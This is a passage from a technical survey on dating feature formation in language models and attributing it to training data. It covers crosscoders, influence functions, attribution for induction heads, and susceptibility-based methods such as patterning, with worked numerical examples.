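where $\hat d_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length one. For three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, each share is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and together they fill the plane's two dimensions. In Pythia, the total fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70 per cent of the dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues take this to mean that the network compresses its initial features to make room for new ones. The total covers only what the crosscoder captures, and it was lower for Pythia-6.9B, whose dictionary was small for its size.

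### When a latent starts to matter for a task

A latent can be present long before the network uses it for a given task, or long after it has stopped. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore dated effects as well as presence. They studied subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo, which trained on 3 trillion tokens, and BLOOM, which is multilingual. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the middle-layer activations changed markedly, and trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of them. The triplets were:

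| Model | Tokens seen at the three checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

A latent's *indirect effect* at a checkpoint is the change that ablating it makes to

$$\ln p(\text{wrong verb}) - \ln p(\text{correct verb})$$

The effect is positive if the latent was helping the model choose the correct verb. Bayazit and colleagues estimated it from gradients, which is much cheaper than ablating every latent. The *relative indirect effect* is each checkpoint's share of the total size:

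$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{|\text{IE}_1| + |\text{IE}_2| + |\text{IE}_3|}$$

One Pythia latent is active on the text "man", usually as a singular noun but also in words such as "manned". Its shares are 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it mattered for agreement at 1 billion tokens, hardly at all at 4 billion, and about as much as before at 286 billion. The shares don't show how much the latent mattered overall, because effects of 0.131, 0.003 and 0.116 would give the same shares as effects a tenth as large. They also leave out the sign of each effect, so the latent could have helped at one checkpoint and hurt at another.

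The fall after 1 billion tokens also appears in a separate crosscoder for the first two checkpoints, so it is probably not specific to one dictionary. There, a latent for words beginning with "man" had 90 per cent of its effect at the earlier checkpoint. The model was getting better at agreement over the same period, so other latents may have replaced the "man" latent. One candidate responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students", and had the largest share of its effect, 0.68, at 4 billion tokens. It is unclear why the "man" latent mattered again later, and with only three checkpoints, its effect could have risen and fallen several times between them.

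Early effects came mostly from latents for particular words or word fragments, and later effects came more often from latents for grammatical categories. A latent for prepositions had 99 per cent of its effect at the last checkpoint. Pythia's accuracy had already levelled off by 4 billion tokens, so the latents behind a skill can keep changing after the skill looks complete. In BLOOM, latents shared between languages replaced some that were specific to one language, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of the important ones.

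Bayazit and colleagues checked both measures by ablating the ten most important latents for each task one at a time. In Pythia, the ratio of a latent's ablation effects at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. The relative indirect effect should correlate more strongly, since it estimates what the ablation measures. The correlation for decoder norms suggests that they are a reasonable but imperfect guide to when a latent matters.

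Any date based on the model's output also depends on the unembedding, which changes during training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested activations separately from the unembedding. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice between two verb forms was still at chance. A latent with no effect on agreement at Pythia's 1-billion-token checkpoint, around step 500, might therefore already represent the subject's number.

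### Attention heads that exchange roles

A head can change roles during training, even though its place in the network is fixed. Tigges and colleagues followed heads throughout Pythia's training, including *name-mover heads*, which attend to the correct name and copy it when the model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main *successor head*, which makes "Friday" more likely after "Thursday", lost that role late in training, just as another head six layers later became better at it. The model's performance on the related tasks stayed steady.

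Tigges and colleagues worked out the final model's algorithm to find out whether it had changed along with the heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer the name mover heads away from it, and the name mover heads copy the remaining name. Another group of heads lowers the probability of the repeated name.

At each checkpoint, the researchers again identified the heads in these roles. For each step of the algorithm, they compared the effect of ablating the expected heads with the effect of ablating all heads that could have contributed. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the full effect, and more than 70 per cent in the last step. These figures stayed stable even when individual heads changed roles, and were also high in larger models.

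Someone who dated only the first name mover head would conclude that the model lost this ability after 30 billion tokens. Anyone making a claim about origin therefore has to specify whether they are explaining a particular head or the algorithm. The tasks were simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that stability could be lower on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

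### Split latents, missing checkpoints and causes

A crosscoder can also split one feature's history across several latents. In their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three latents that were all active on long stretches of repeated text. Each existed only during its own period of training, starting and ending abruptly. The researchers searched dictionaries of different sizes for latents with similar directions. Larger dictionaries contained more of these latents in total, but nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one in use. The curve for any one of them would therefore make the feature seem to appear suddenly, when mostly the crosscoder had switched to a different latent to represent it. Ge and colleagues found such splits rarely, mainly among latents that are active much of the time, and suggest that small but real changes in activity cause them.

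A crosscoder can also make the opposite error. If two different features are active on the same inputs at different points in training, it will represent them as one latent, because it matches features only by when they are active. Before relying on a date, it would help to look for latents with similar directions at neighbouring checkpoints, and to examine what the latent does early and late in training.

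Checkpoint spacing limits the precision of every date. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, an interval of about a billion tokens that ends where Ge and colleagues place their turning point. Their last eight checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, so a latent that first appears at one of them could have formed anywhere in the previous 29 billion tokens, which is far too much text to search by hand for a cause.

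The choice of checkpoints can remove almost all of a class of features from the results. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to Pythia-1B's unembedding weights instead of its activations, and found that 24 per cent of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02 per cent did.

Even a precise date doesn't identify a cause, because many things change at once. In Pythia, latents start to form and turn at about step 1,000. The unembedding reorganises between about steps 500 and 1,600, according to He and colleagues. The initial increase in the learning rate ends at step 1,430. Any of these could influence the others, or they could share a cause.

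To separate two of the possibilities, He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million parameters on the same data from the same starting weights. Quadrupling the learning rate of the unembedding alone moved the median peak of its features from step 64 to step 32, and dividing that rate by four moved the peak to step 128. Halving the period over which the learning rate increased had no visible effect. Each condition had only one run, and each shift was a single checkpoint. The final losses differed by at most 0.06, so an optimiser setting changed when the features developed without much changing how well the final model predicted text.

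## Tracing a feature to training examples with influence functions

Even when researchers know roughly when a feature formed, its cause could be anywhere in a very long stretch of training text, up to 29 billion tokens between two late Pythia checkpoints. They could delete one example from that stretch, retrain the model and measure the feature, but testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs. An *influence function* avoids this retraining by using gradients to estimate how a measured quantity would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight.

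### The formula on four numbers

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and four training examples, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, the average loss is lowest when $\theta$ equals the mean of the examples, which is 4. We want to know how much $\theta$ would change if we trained the model without the 10.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, begin the general derivation by giving one example $z_m$ an extra weight $\epsilon$:

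$$\bar L(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta)$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average loss over all $N$ examples, and $\theta^*$ is the setting of the weights that makes the total smallest. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training. Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes the example, because the extra term cancels the example's own share of the average.

At the minimum the total gradient is zero. When $\epsilon$ changes slightly, the minimum moves by some small $\Delta\theta$. The gradient of the average loss was zero before the move, so afterwards it is about $H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. The total is zero again when $H\Delta\theta + \epsilon\nabla L(z_m, \theta^*) = 0$, so

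$$\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

For the number 10, the gradient is $4 - 10 = -6$, the second derivative is 1 and $\epsilon$ is $-\tfrac14$. The formula therefore predicts a shift of −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2.

The exact answer is $\Delta\theta = 6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, and the formula keeps only the slope at zero, $6\epsilon$. In other words, it ignores the fact that removing a number also removes a quarter of the curvature that held $\theta$ in place. The same thing happens for the other numbers:

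| Number removed | Predicted shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

Every prediction is three-quarters of the true value, so the ranking is right but the sizes are too small. With $N$ numbers the ratio is $(N-1)/N$, so the error from removing one of a million would be negligible. Removing a tenth of them together would still make the prediction 10 per cent too small.

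Researchers usually care about some measurement $f$ of the model more than about the parameters themselves. By the chain rule, the influence of $z_m$ on $f$ is

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

and multiplying it by $\epsilon$ gives the predicted change. A positive influence means that more weight on the example would raise $f$.

### The inverse Hessian and EK-FAC

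With many parameters, $H^{-1}$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights in each direction. If the curvature is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, equal gradients move the weights 1/100 as far along the first as along the second. Comparing two gradients alone would miss this difference.

The Hessian is far too large to compute for a language model. A single weight matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its Hessian would have 5.6 trillion entries. A method called K-FAC uses the fact that the gradient for such a matrix, at one token, is the product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $g$ at its output. If $a$ and $g$ vary independently, the curvature splits into two small matrices:

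$$H \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$. In the example, $A$ and $S$ together have about 10 million entries, and inverting each one separately gives the inverse of their product. K-FAC also treats the layers as independent.

The assumption that $a$ and $g$ are independent is often poor. *EK-FAC*, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them directly from gradients. Grosse and colleagues used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They computed $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once for each measurement, after which scoring a training example took only its gradient and a dot product. (Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse altogether by sampling weights near the trained ones.)

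The derivation's assumptions don't hold for neural networks. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, so the Hessian may have directions with zero or negative curvature. Grosse and colleagues replace it with a substitute that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called *damping*. With these changes, the formula instead approximates how the weights would move if the loss on one example counted for more while a penalty kept the weights and predictions close to their current values.

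Grosse and colleagues expect the estimate to miss the formation of complex circuits because it is so local. This is a serious problem for anyone using it to explain induction heads, so a retraining test is essential.

### From a test loss to an attention head

Most work on influence measures the effect of examples on a model's output. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues measured the effect on one internal unit. For an induction head, the method has four steps:

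1. Choose a head and find when it forms. In Pythia-14M, Chen and colleagues chose head 3 of layer 3 and studied steps 1,000 to 1,999, which cover the steep rise in its prefix-matching score.
2. Restrict the calculation to the head's own parameters, which are its query, key, value and output matrices. The query and key matrices share one curvature estimate, because attention depends on how they interact.
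3. Replace the test loss with a probe of the head's behaviour. The probe repeats a block of random tokens and adds up how much the head directly raises the logit of the correct next token.
4. Score every training sequence from that period and rank them.

If $\theta_h$ stands for the head's parameters and $f$ for the probe, the score of a sequence $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f^\top\, \hat H_{\theta_h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)$$

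where $\hat H$ is the EK-FAC estimate. For Pythia-14M this meant scoring 1,024,000 sequences. Chen and colleagues also traced previous-token heads, using only the query and key matrices and probing how much attention the head gives to the token just before.

The probe has to cover the whole behaviour. A narrower probe, which measured only whether the head attended to the right position, selected examples that did less to speed up the head's formation.

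### Deleting and duplicating the top examples

Chen and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, keeping the original settings, data order and seeds. In some runs they deleted the top-ranked sequences by masking their gradients, and in others they inserted extra copies. Deletion delayed or suppressed the rise of the head's score, and duplication made the score rise sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random sequences had little effect.

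They describe the selected set as at most 10 per cent of the data. For Pythia-14M it was 100,000 of the 1,024,000 sequences in the formation period, but for duplication in the 160M model it was closer to 12 per cent. The 100,000 sequences are less than 0.1 per cent of Pythia's full training run.

Much of the top-ranked text was highly repetitive, and some of it looked like junk:

- XML files in which long strings of encoded data recur with small changes
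- LaTeX, program code and database rows
- a string consisting of "Aczg" over and over

The top 10 per cent of sequences accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Sequences chosen for one induction head also scored about ten times higher for other induction heads than for other kinds of heads. Deleting or duplicating these sequences changed the other induction heads too. The ranking therefore seems to reflect the copying mechanism in general more than one particular head.

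Experiments by Aoyama and colleagues had already made repetition a likely explanation. To test whether the ranking found anything beyond repetition, Chen and colleagues built a control set matched for repeated pairs and triples, subject area, and entropy. The top-ranked sequences still had a stronger effect than the control set.

### Pace and existence

The heads ended up with similar scores whether Chen and colleagues deleted the top sequences or duplicated them, so the deleted sequences can't have been necessary for the head to form at all. The researchers present deletion as evidence that the selected sequences are necessary for the head and duplication as evidence that they are sufficient, but the results support a weaker claim.

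Two further experiments support this. When the researchers randomly masked 95 per cent of the sequences in the formation period, the head's score still rose noticeably. They also replaced the influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training, and these worked about as well. Influential text was spread evenly through the period, even though the head's rise was sudden.

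Chen and colleagues suggest that useful gradients accumulate until the head forms, and that repetitive text supplies more of them per sequence. If so, the top examples determine how quickly the head forms, but whether it forms at all depends on the wider distribution of text. This fits the earlier experiments, in which induction heads didn't form when there was too little repetition and were weaker when the loss never rewarded copying.

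The Pythia-14M data support the claim that removing these 100,000 sequences delays the induction head compared with removing 100,000 random ones. They don't show that the head exists because of those sequences, and filtering out the XML would not prevent induction heads from forming.

### In-context learning and synthetic text

The same interventions changed how well the models used context, which Chen and colleagues measured by subtracting the average loss on the first 50 tokens of a text from the loss on the 500th. Duplicating the influential sequences improved this score and deleting them made it worse, matching the changes in the induction head.

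Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But they intervened on the text, and repetitive text could strengthen the heads and improve in-context learning separately. They acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible. Ablations by Olsson and colleagues make it more likely that the text improves in-context learning through the heads, at least in small models. The in-context learning score mostly measures how much a model gains from a long context, and copying is an easy way to gain, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of learning from a prompt.

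A further test used artificial text. Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 top-ranked sequences for Pythia-14M and had a language model turn them into about 900 templates, then write programs that generate new text from each template. They inserted this text into the training of all four models and compared the induction scores at the end of the formation period:

| | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
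| Normal training | 0.432 | 0.472 | 0.304 | 0.508 |
| With synthetic text | 0.485 | 0.523 | 0.352 | 0.558 |
| Increase | 12.3% | 10.8% | 15.8% | 9.8% |

These figures measure how far the heads had developed by a certain step, so they also reflect how quickly the heads developed. They still suggest that the structure of the text matters more than its content, and that the relevant structure is similar across these sizes.

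Templates derived from the 160M model's own top sequences raised its score by only 2.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues emphasise how well the 14M patterns transfer, but if the rankings were equally good at both sizes, the 160M model's own patterns should have done about as well as the 14M ones. The method may work less well for larger models, or the difference may be noise.

### Effects outside the head's own parameters

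Restricting the calculation to one head leaves out any effect a training example has through earlier parts of the network. An induction head normally depends on a previous-token head, so text that helped build the previous-token head could be essential to induction and still get a low score. In Pythia-14M, the previous-token head that Chen and colleagues studied formed between steps 0 and 1,199, but their scores for the induction head start at step 1,000. They deliberately left out these indirect effects, because adding up influence along the whole path would make it unclear which head an example had affected.

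Induction behaviour can also shift between heads. In the 160M model, some heads lost it after an intervention while others gained it, and one head's score fell by 0.26. A ranking for one head could therefore be a poor guide to the whole mechanism.

The method also runs on larger models. Tracing a head took 80 GPU-hours for OLMo-2-1B and 384 for OLMo-2-7B. The top-ranked sequences for these models included lists of similar phrases, tables of months and values, and web-page code, which are looser forms of repetition. Chen and colleagues did not retrain either model, so the rankings are plausible but untested at these sizes.

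### How well influence scores predict retraining

The standard check on an attribution method is the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a different subset of the data, and correlate the predicted changes with the actual ones. A score of 1 means the method ranks the changes perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The number of training runs required limits how often researchers do this, but *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) cuts that number by a factor of two to five by correcting for training noise.

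*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to models learning arithmetic from scratch. Its method differentiates through the training steps instead of using EK-FAC, so it should suit a skill that is still forming. The score was between 0.86 and 0.99 for four 100-step stretches of training in a 152-million-parameter model, but only 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance, over the full run of an 86-million-parameter model. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint, with no correction for curvature, also did no better than chance.

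Rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over when Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser (the rank correlation was at most 0.09). Patterns across kinds of text were much more stable. The model solved none of 200 test problems when all the worked examples were withheld from training, compared with 148 after an equally large random deletion, though the worked examples also shared the format of the test. Claims about a kind of text, such as repetitive markup, are therefore more reliable than claims about particular documents.

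Text can also score highly without having the property the researcher is looking for. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence they could find containing a certain grammatical construction removed. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

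The share depended heavily on the construction. With the best influence method, it reached 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". Many of the other sentences were related to the construction. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the share was at most 35 per cent, and most of the influential sentences mentioned just one of the two things the fact connects. Overall, K-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods. All these models were small, and they were trained with only one seed for each amount of data.

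### Searching for similar text

Searching for similar training text takes much less compute than calculating influence. Barez and colleagues describe the strictest version, which searches the training data for exact or near-exact matches to an output and can reveal memorised passages. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model built so that users can trace an output to concepts and retrieve similar training data.

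Similarity isn't an estimate of how much removing a training text would change the result. In the example with four numbers, removing 3, the number most similar to the fitted value of 4, changes the result least, while removing 10, the least similar, changes it most. A network may also have learned a fact before it reached the passage that states it best, in which case that passage would have produced little gradient.

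A search can find the relevant text better than an influence method. In the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, a standard keyword search found the removed sentences with reflexives every time, since a single word such as "himself" identifies them. But only the retraining showed that those sentences had mattered. A search is therefore a reasonable way to choose what to delete, but the text must still be deleted and the model retrained to test its effect.

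Similarly, searching a model's training data for passages that activate a latent finds text that the finished network treats in a certain way, but that text may not be what trained the network to do so.

### Tracing a direction or a latent

For sparse autoencoder latents, Chen and colleagues give only examples. They show the top-ranked training text for two latents in Pythia-70M, one associated with LaTeX mathematical notation and the other with line breaks. The text seems to fit the latents, but a search for activating passages might well have found similar text, and they did not retrain the model to test the attributions.

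Their suggested set-up for latents has a deeper problem because it restricts the calculation to the latent's encoder and decoder weights, which belong to the dictionary, not the network. Explaining how the network came to represent something requires a calculation over the network's own parameters. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses those parameters and replaces the test loss with the activation of a latent or probe direction.

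In an early study, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) retrained networks to test where a direction came from. They first trained probes on an image classifier for two concepts, snakes and transitions from fine to coarse texture. For each concept, they removed up to 10,000 of the images that an attribution method ranked highest, out of roughly 128,000, and retrained the classifier. New probes detected both concepts as accurately as before.

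Konz and colleagues conclude that learning a concept depends on many examples rather than a special few, which resembles the result for induction heads. But their test was rather lenient. The new probes trained on the full set of labelled concept images, so they could have detected snakes using general visual features even if the classifier had learned less about snakes. The test set for texture transitions had only 20 images, too few to reveal a small decline.

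Two later studies come closer to latents but measure something else when they retrain:

- Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, blocked parts of the gradient while training small models, and some features became harder for probes to detect. For latents of Gemma 2, they only estimated influence around the finished model.
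- Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how fine-tuning examples changed the relationship between 75 latents and a model's refusals. Retraining without examples that mainly affected the wrong latents raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, but this doesn't show whether any latent would have failed to form.

None of these studies retrained a network to see whether a particular latent would still appear. This is feasible for a small model, which a researcher could train on the full data, on the data without the top-ranked text, and on the data without an equal amount of random text, using several seeds for each. Separate dictionaries would differ even if the removed text had no effect, so it would be better to fit one crosscoder to all the networks and compare how strongly the latent is present in each. Measuring it at several checkpoints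 would also show whether removing the text prevented the latent or only delayed it.

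## Measuring how internal parts respond to changes in the data

Classical influence functions assume that the loss has a single sharp minimum, which neural networks seldom have. Another family of methods instead samples many settings of the weights near the trained ones and uses them to estimate how part of the network, such as an attention head, would respond to a shift in the data. Most of this work comes from the research organisation Timaeus and its collaborators. It builds on *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models where different weights can compute the same function.

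### How tightly the data constrain a solution

Suppose two weights, $u$ and $v$, both have trained values of zero. If moving them raises the loss by $u^2 + v^2$, the settings that raise it by less than $\epsilon$ fill a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$. If the network uses only the sum of the two weights, so that the loss rises by $(u+v)^2$, these settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the disc's area but narrows the strip by only 29 per cent, because the data don't constrain $u - v$.

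The *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$ measures this. Near the trained weights, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A direction contributes ½ if the loss rises quadratically along it, less if the loss starts out flatter, and nothing if the loss doesn't change. A low coefficient means that the weights near the solution can vary a lot with little increase in loss.

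To estimate $\lambda$, researchers treat the weights $w$ as uncertain and give each setting a probability:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, $w^*$ is the trained setting, $\beta$ sets how strongly a high loss counts against a setting, and $\gamma$ keeps the distribution close to $w^*$. The distribution is a Bayesian *posterior* restricted to the neighbourhood of one trained network. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD) draws samples from it by repeatedly taking a small gradient step, adding random noise and pulling the weights slightly back towards $w^*$. The estimate of $\lambda$ is the samples' average rise in loss above the loss at $w^*$, multiplied by $n\beta$. For one weight with loss $w^2/2$ and a negligible pull, the average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$, which gives the correct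 value of ½.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains that the coefficient also affects the posterior, which favours the solution with the lower coefficient when two solutions have equal loss. The odds are roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ to one, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between the coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of ½, the odds are about 100 to one.

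### Susceptibility as a covariance

Let $\phi$ be any number that depends on the weights, and let a fraction $h$ of the data come from a new source instead of the original one. The *susceptibility* of $\phi$ is the rate at which its average over the posterior changes as $h$ rises from zero:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\phi, \Delta L\big]$$

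$\Delta L(w)$ is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. The second equality holds because the shift multiplies the probability of each setting by a factor proportional to $e^{-n\beta h \Delta L(w)}$. Settings that do relatively well on the new source become more likely. The average of $\phi$ rises if those settings also tend to have a high $\phi$, and stays the same if $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ are uncorrelated. Researchers can therefore estimate the response to any change in the data from one set of samples, without changing the data.

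Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, chose a $\phi$ that belongs to one part of the network. They let only that part's weights vary and measured how much the overall loss rose. The new source can be as small as a single token in its context. In this invented example, a program draws four settings of an attention head's weights:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Susceptibility |
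|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in overall loss ($\phi$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Relative loss on token A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | −2.5 |
| Relative loss on token B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Relative loss on token C | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | +2.5 |

Settings of the head that are bad overall are especially bad at predicting token A, which suggests that the head normally helps predict it. Baker and colleagues call this *expression* and the opposite pattern, seen for token C, *suppression*. They first subtract each head's average, so the signs are relative to other tokens.

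### Finding the induction circuit in a response matrix

Baker and colleagues applied this to a three-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text and put the susceptibilities in a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis to look for patterns that many tokens and heads shared.

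The first principal component explained 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. All the heads had similar values on it, and it mostly separated the starts of words from the ends. The second component explained only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent respectively, but it separated the two induction heads and the three first-layer heads that feed them from all the other heads, the same split that earlier work on this model had found. Among the tokens, it separated word endings from *induction patterns*, in which an unusual pair of tokens occurs for the second time. The split between heads appeared in all four training runs with different seeds.

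This links a part of the network to a pattern in the text without any dictionary. The values correlated little with the effects of ablation, so the two contain different information. But the researchers already knew which heads to look for, and in an unfamiliar model it would be harder to recognise a component with 0.4 per cent of the variance as a circuit. The third component's link to closing brackets was less clear, and it included one head whose role was uncertain.

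### The clusters of Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same measurements to build a catalogue. They took 60,000 tokens, each with its context, from each of 13 parts of the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. For each of these 780,000 pairs, they calculated a vector containing the susceptibility of every attention head in Pythia-14M.

They connected each pair to the pairs with the most similar vectors and searched the resulting graph for clusters with low *conductance*, the share of a cluster's connections that lead out of it. They found 510. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the researchers checked them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of the members.

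The clusters depend on how a token is used as well as which token it is. The asterisk falls into two clusters when it means multiplication and a different one when it marks emphasis in formatted text. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables that follow a multiplication sign. Some clusters form chains. In HTML, the code behind web pages, separate clusters contain the bracket that opens a tag, the tag's name, attributes such as "class", the equals sign and quotation mark, the bracket that ends the tag, and the parts of the closing tag. Bricken and colleagues had found a very similar chain among the latents of a one-layer model.

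Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with a theory of *modes*, which are patterns in how contexts predict the next token. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, the same modes account for both, and the network should respond to them similarly. Nobody can calculate the modes of real text, because that would require the true probability of every continuation. The link between a particular cluster and a mode is therefore a hypothesis.

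Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with sparse autoencoder latents, using dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a larger model than Pythia-14M. A cluster matched a latent if the latent was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and seldom active on tokens from other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a match. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into this figure. Each token belongs to at most one cluster, while several latents are usually active at once, so the two catalogues can't correspond one to one. Because the dictionaries describe a different network, a match also can't confirm that a particular latent is a property of Pythia-14M. The matches do suggest that networks trained on the same text learn to distinguish some of the same patterns, and that two very different methods can detect them.

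The clusters also held together when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the vectors with larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. New searches in those models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, perhaps because sampling is harder in larger networks.

### How far a response explains an origin

A cluster points to a candidate cause because its members are pieces of training text to which the network responds in the same way. It therefore comes closer to explaining how training produced a feature than a latent named after the passages that activate it. But a susceptibility compares two distributions over weights near the end of one training run, not two separate runs.

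Text that was essential for building an attention head early in training may have almost no effect on the finished head, and the head may have formed without some of the text that now affects it strongly. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes a related distinction between an average over weights near the current ones and what a network does when training continues. A cluster is therefore a good source of hypotheses about which text to remove or add before training again.

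### Patterning

Wang and Murfet turn the calculation around. They start from a desired change in the network and work out which change in the data should produce it, a procedure they call *patterning*. To first order, and leaving out constant factors, a data shift $dh$ changes the measured quantities by $d\mu = \chi\, dh$. Imagine a network with two measured parts and two kinds of text:

$$\begin{pmatrix} d\mu_1 \\ d\mu_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} dh_1 \\ dh_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

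Changing the first part by 1 takes a shift of 0.5 in the first kind of text. Changing the second part by 1 takes a shift of 2 in the second kind, because that part is only weakly coupled to that text. Weakly coupled parts therefore need the largest shifts, and first-order estimates are least reliable for large shifts.

In a real matrix, every kind of text affects every part. A singular value decomposition finds combinations of text $v_\alpha$ and combinations of parts $u_\alpha$ that pair off as in the example, with strengths $\sigma_\alpha$. The smallest data shift that achieves the target is

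$$dh = \sum_{\alpha:\,\sigma_\alpha>0} \frac{1}{\sigma_\alpha}\,(u_\alpha^\top d\mu)\, v_\alpha$$

If no combination of text affects a part, no shift in the data can achieve the change.

Wang and Murfet first tested this on the three-million-parameter model. They scored training tokens on the second principal component, the one linked to induction. Then they trained new models, multiplying the loss on the tokens with the strongest induction scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four seeds for each weight. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with zero weight. With double or quadruple weight, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with quadruple weight often had three.

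This is a proper retraining experiment, and it supports a claim about the whole class of repeated patterns, whereas deleting the most influential sequences only delayed the formation of the heads in Pythia-14M. However, the method selected much the same tokens a person would have chosen after reading earlier work on induction. Also, none of the four conditions gave zero weight to an equal number of other tokens. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* included such a control, which had almost no effect on copying.

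### Choosing between two bracket algorithms

In the second test, small transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested, as in "(())". The training data left out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A model could therefore get perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets of each kind. Testing it on the missing sequences shows which algorithm it learned, because a model that checks the nesting rejects them all, while one that counts accepts them all. With the original data, most models learned to count.

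Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the local learning coefficient of the two solutions. Two kinds of sequence stood out, both incorrect under either rule:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. They raised the coefficient of the nesting solution.
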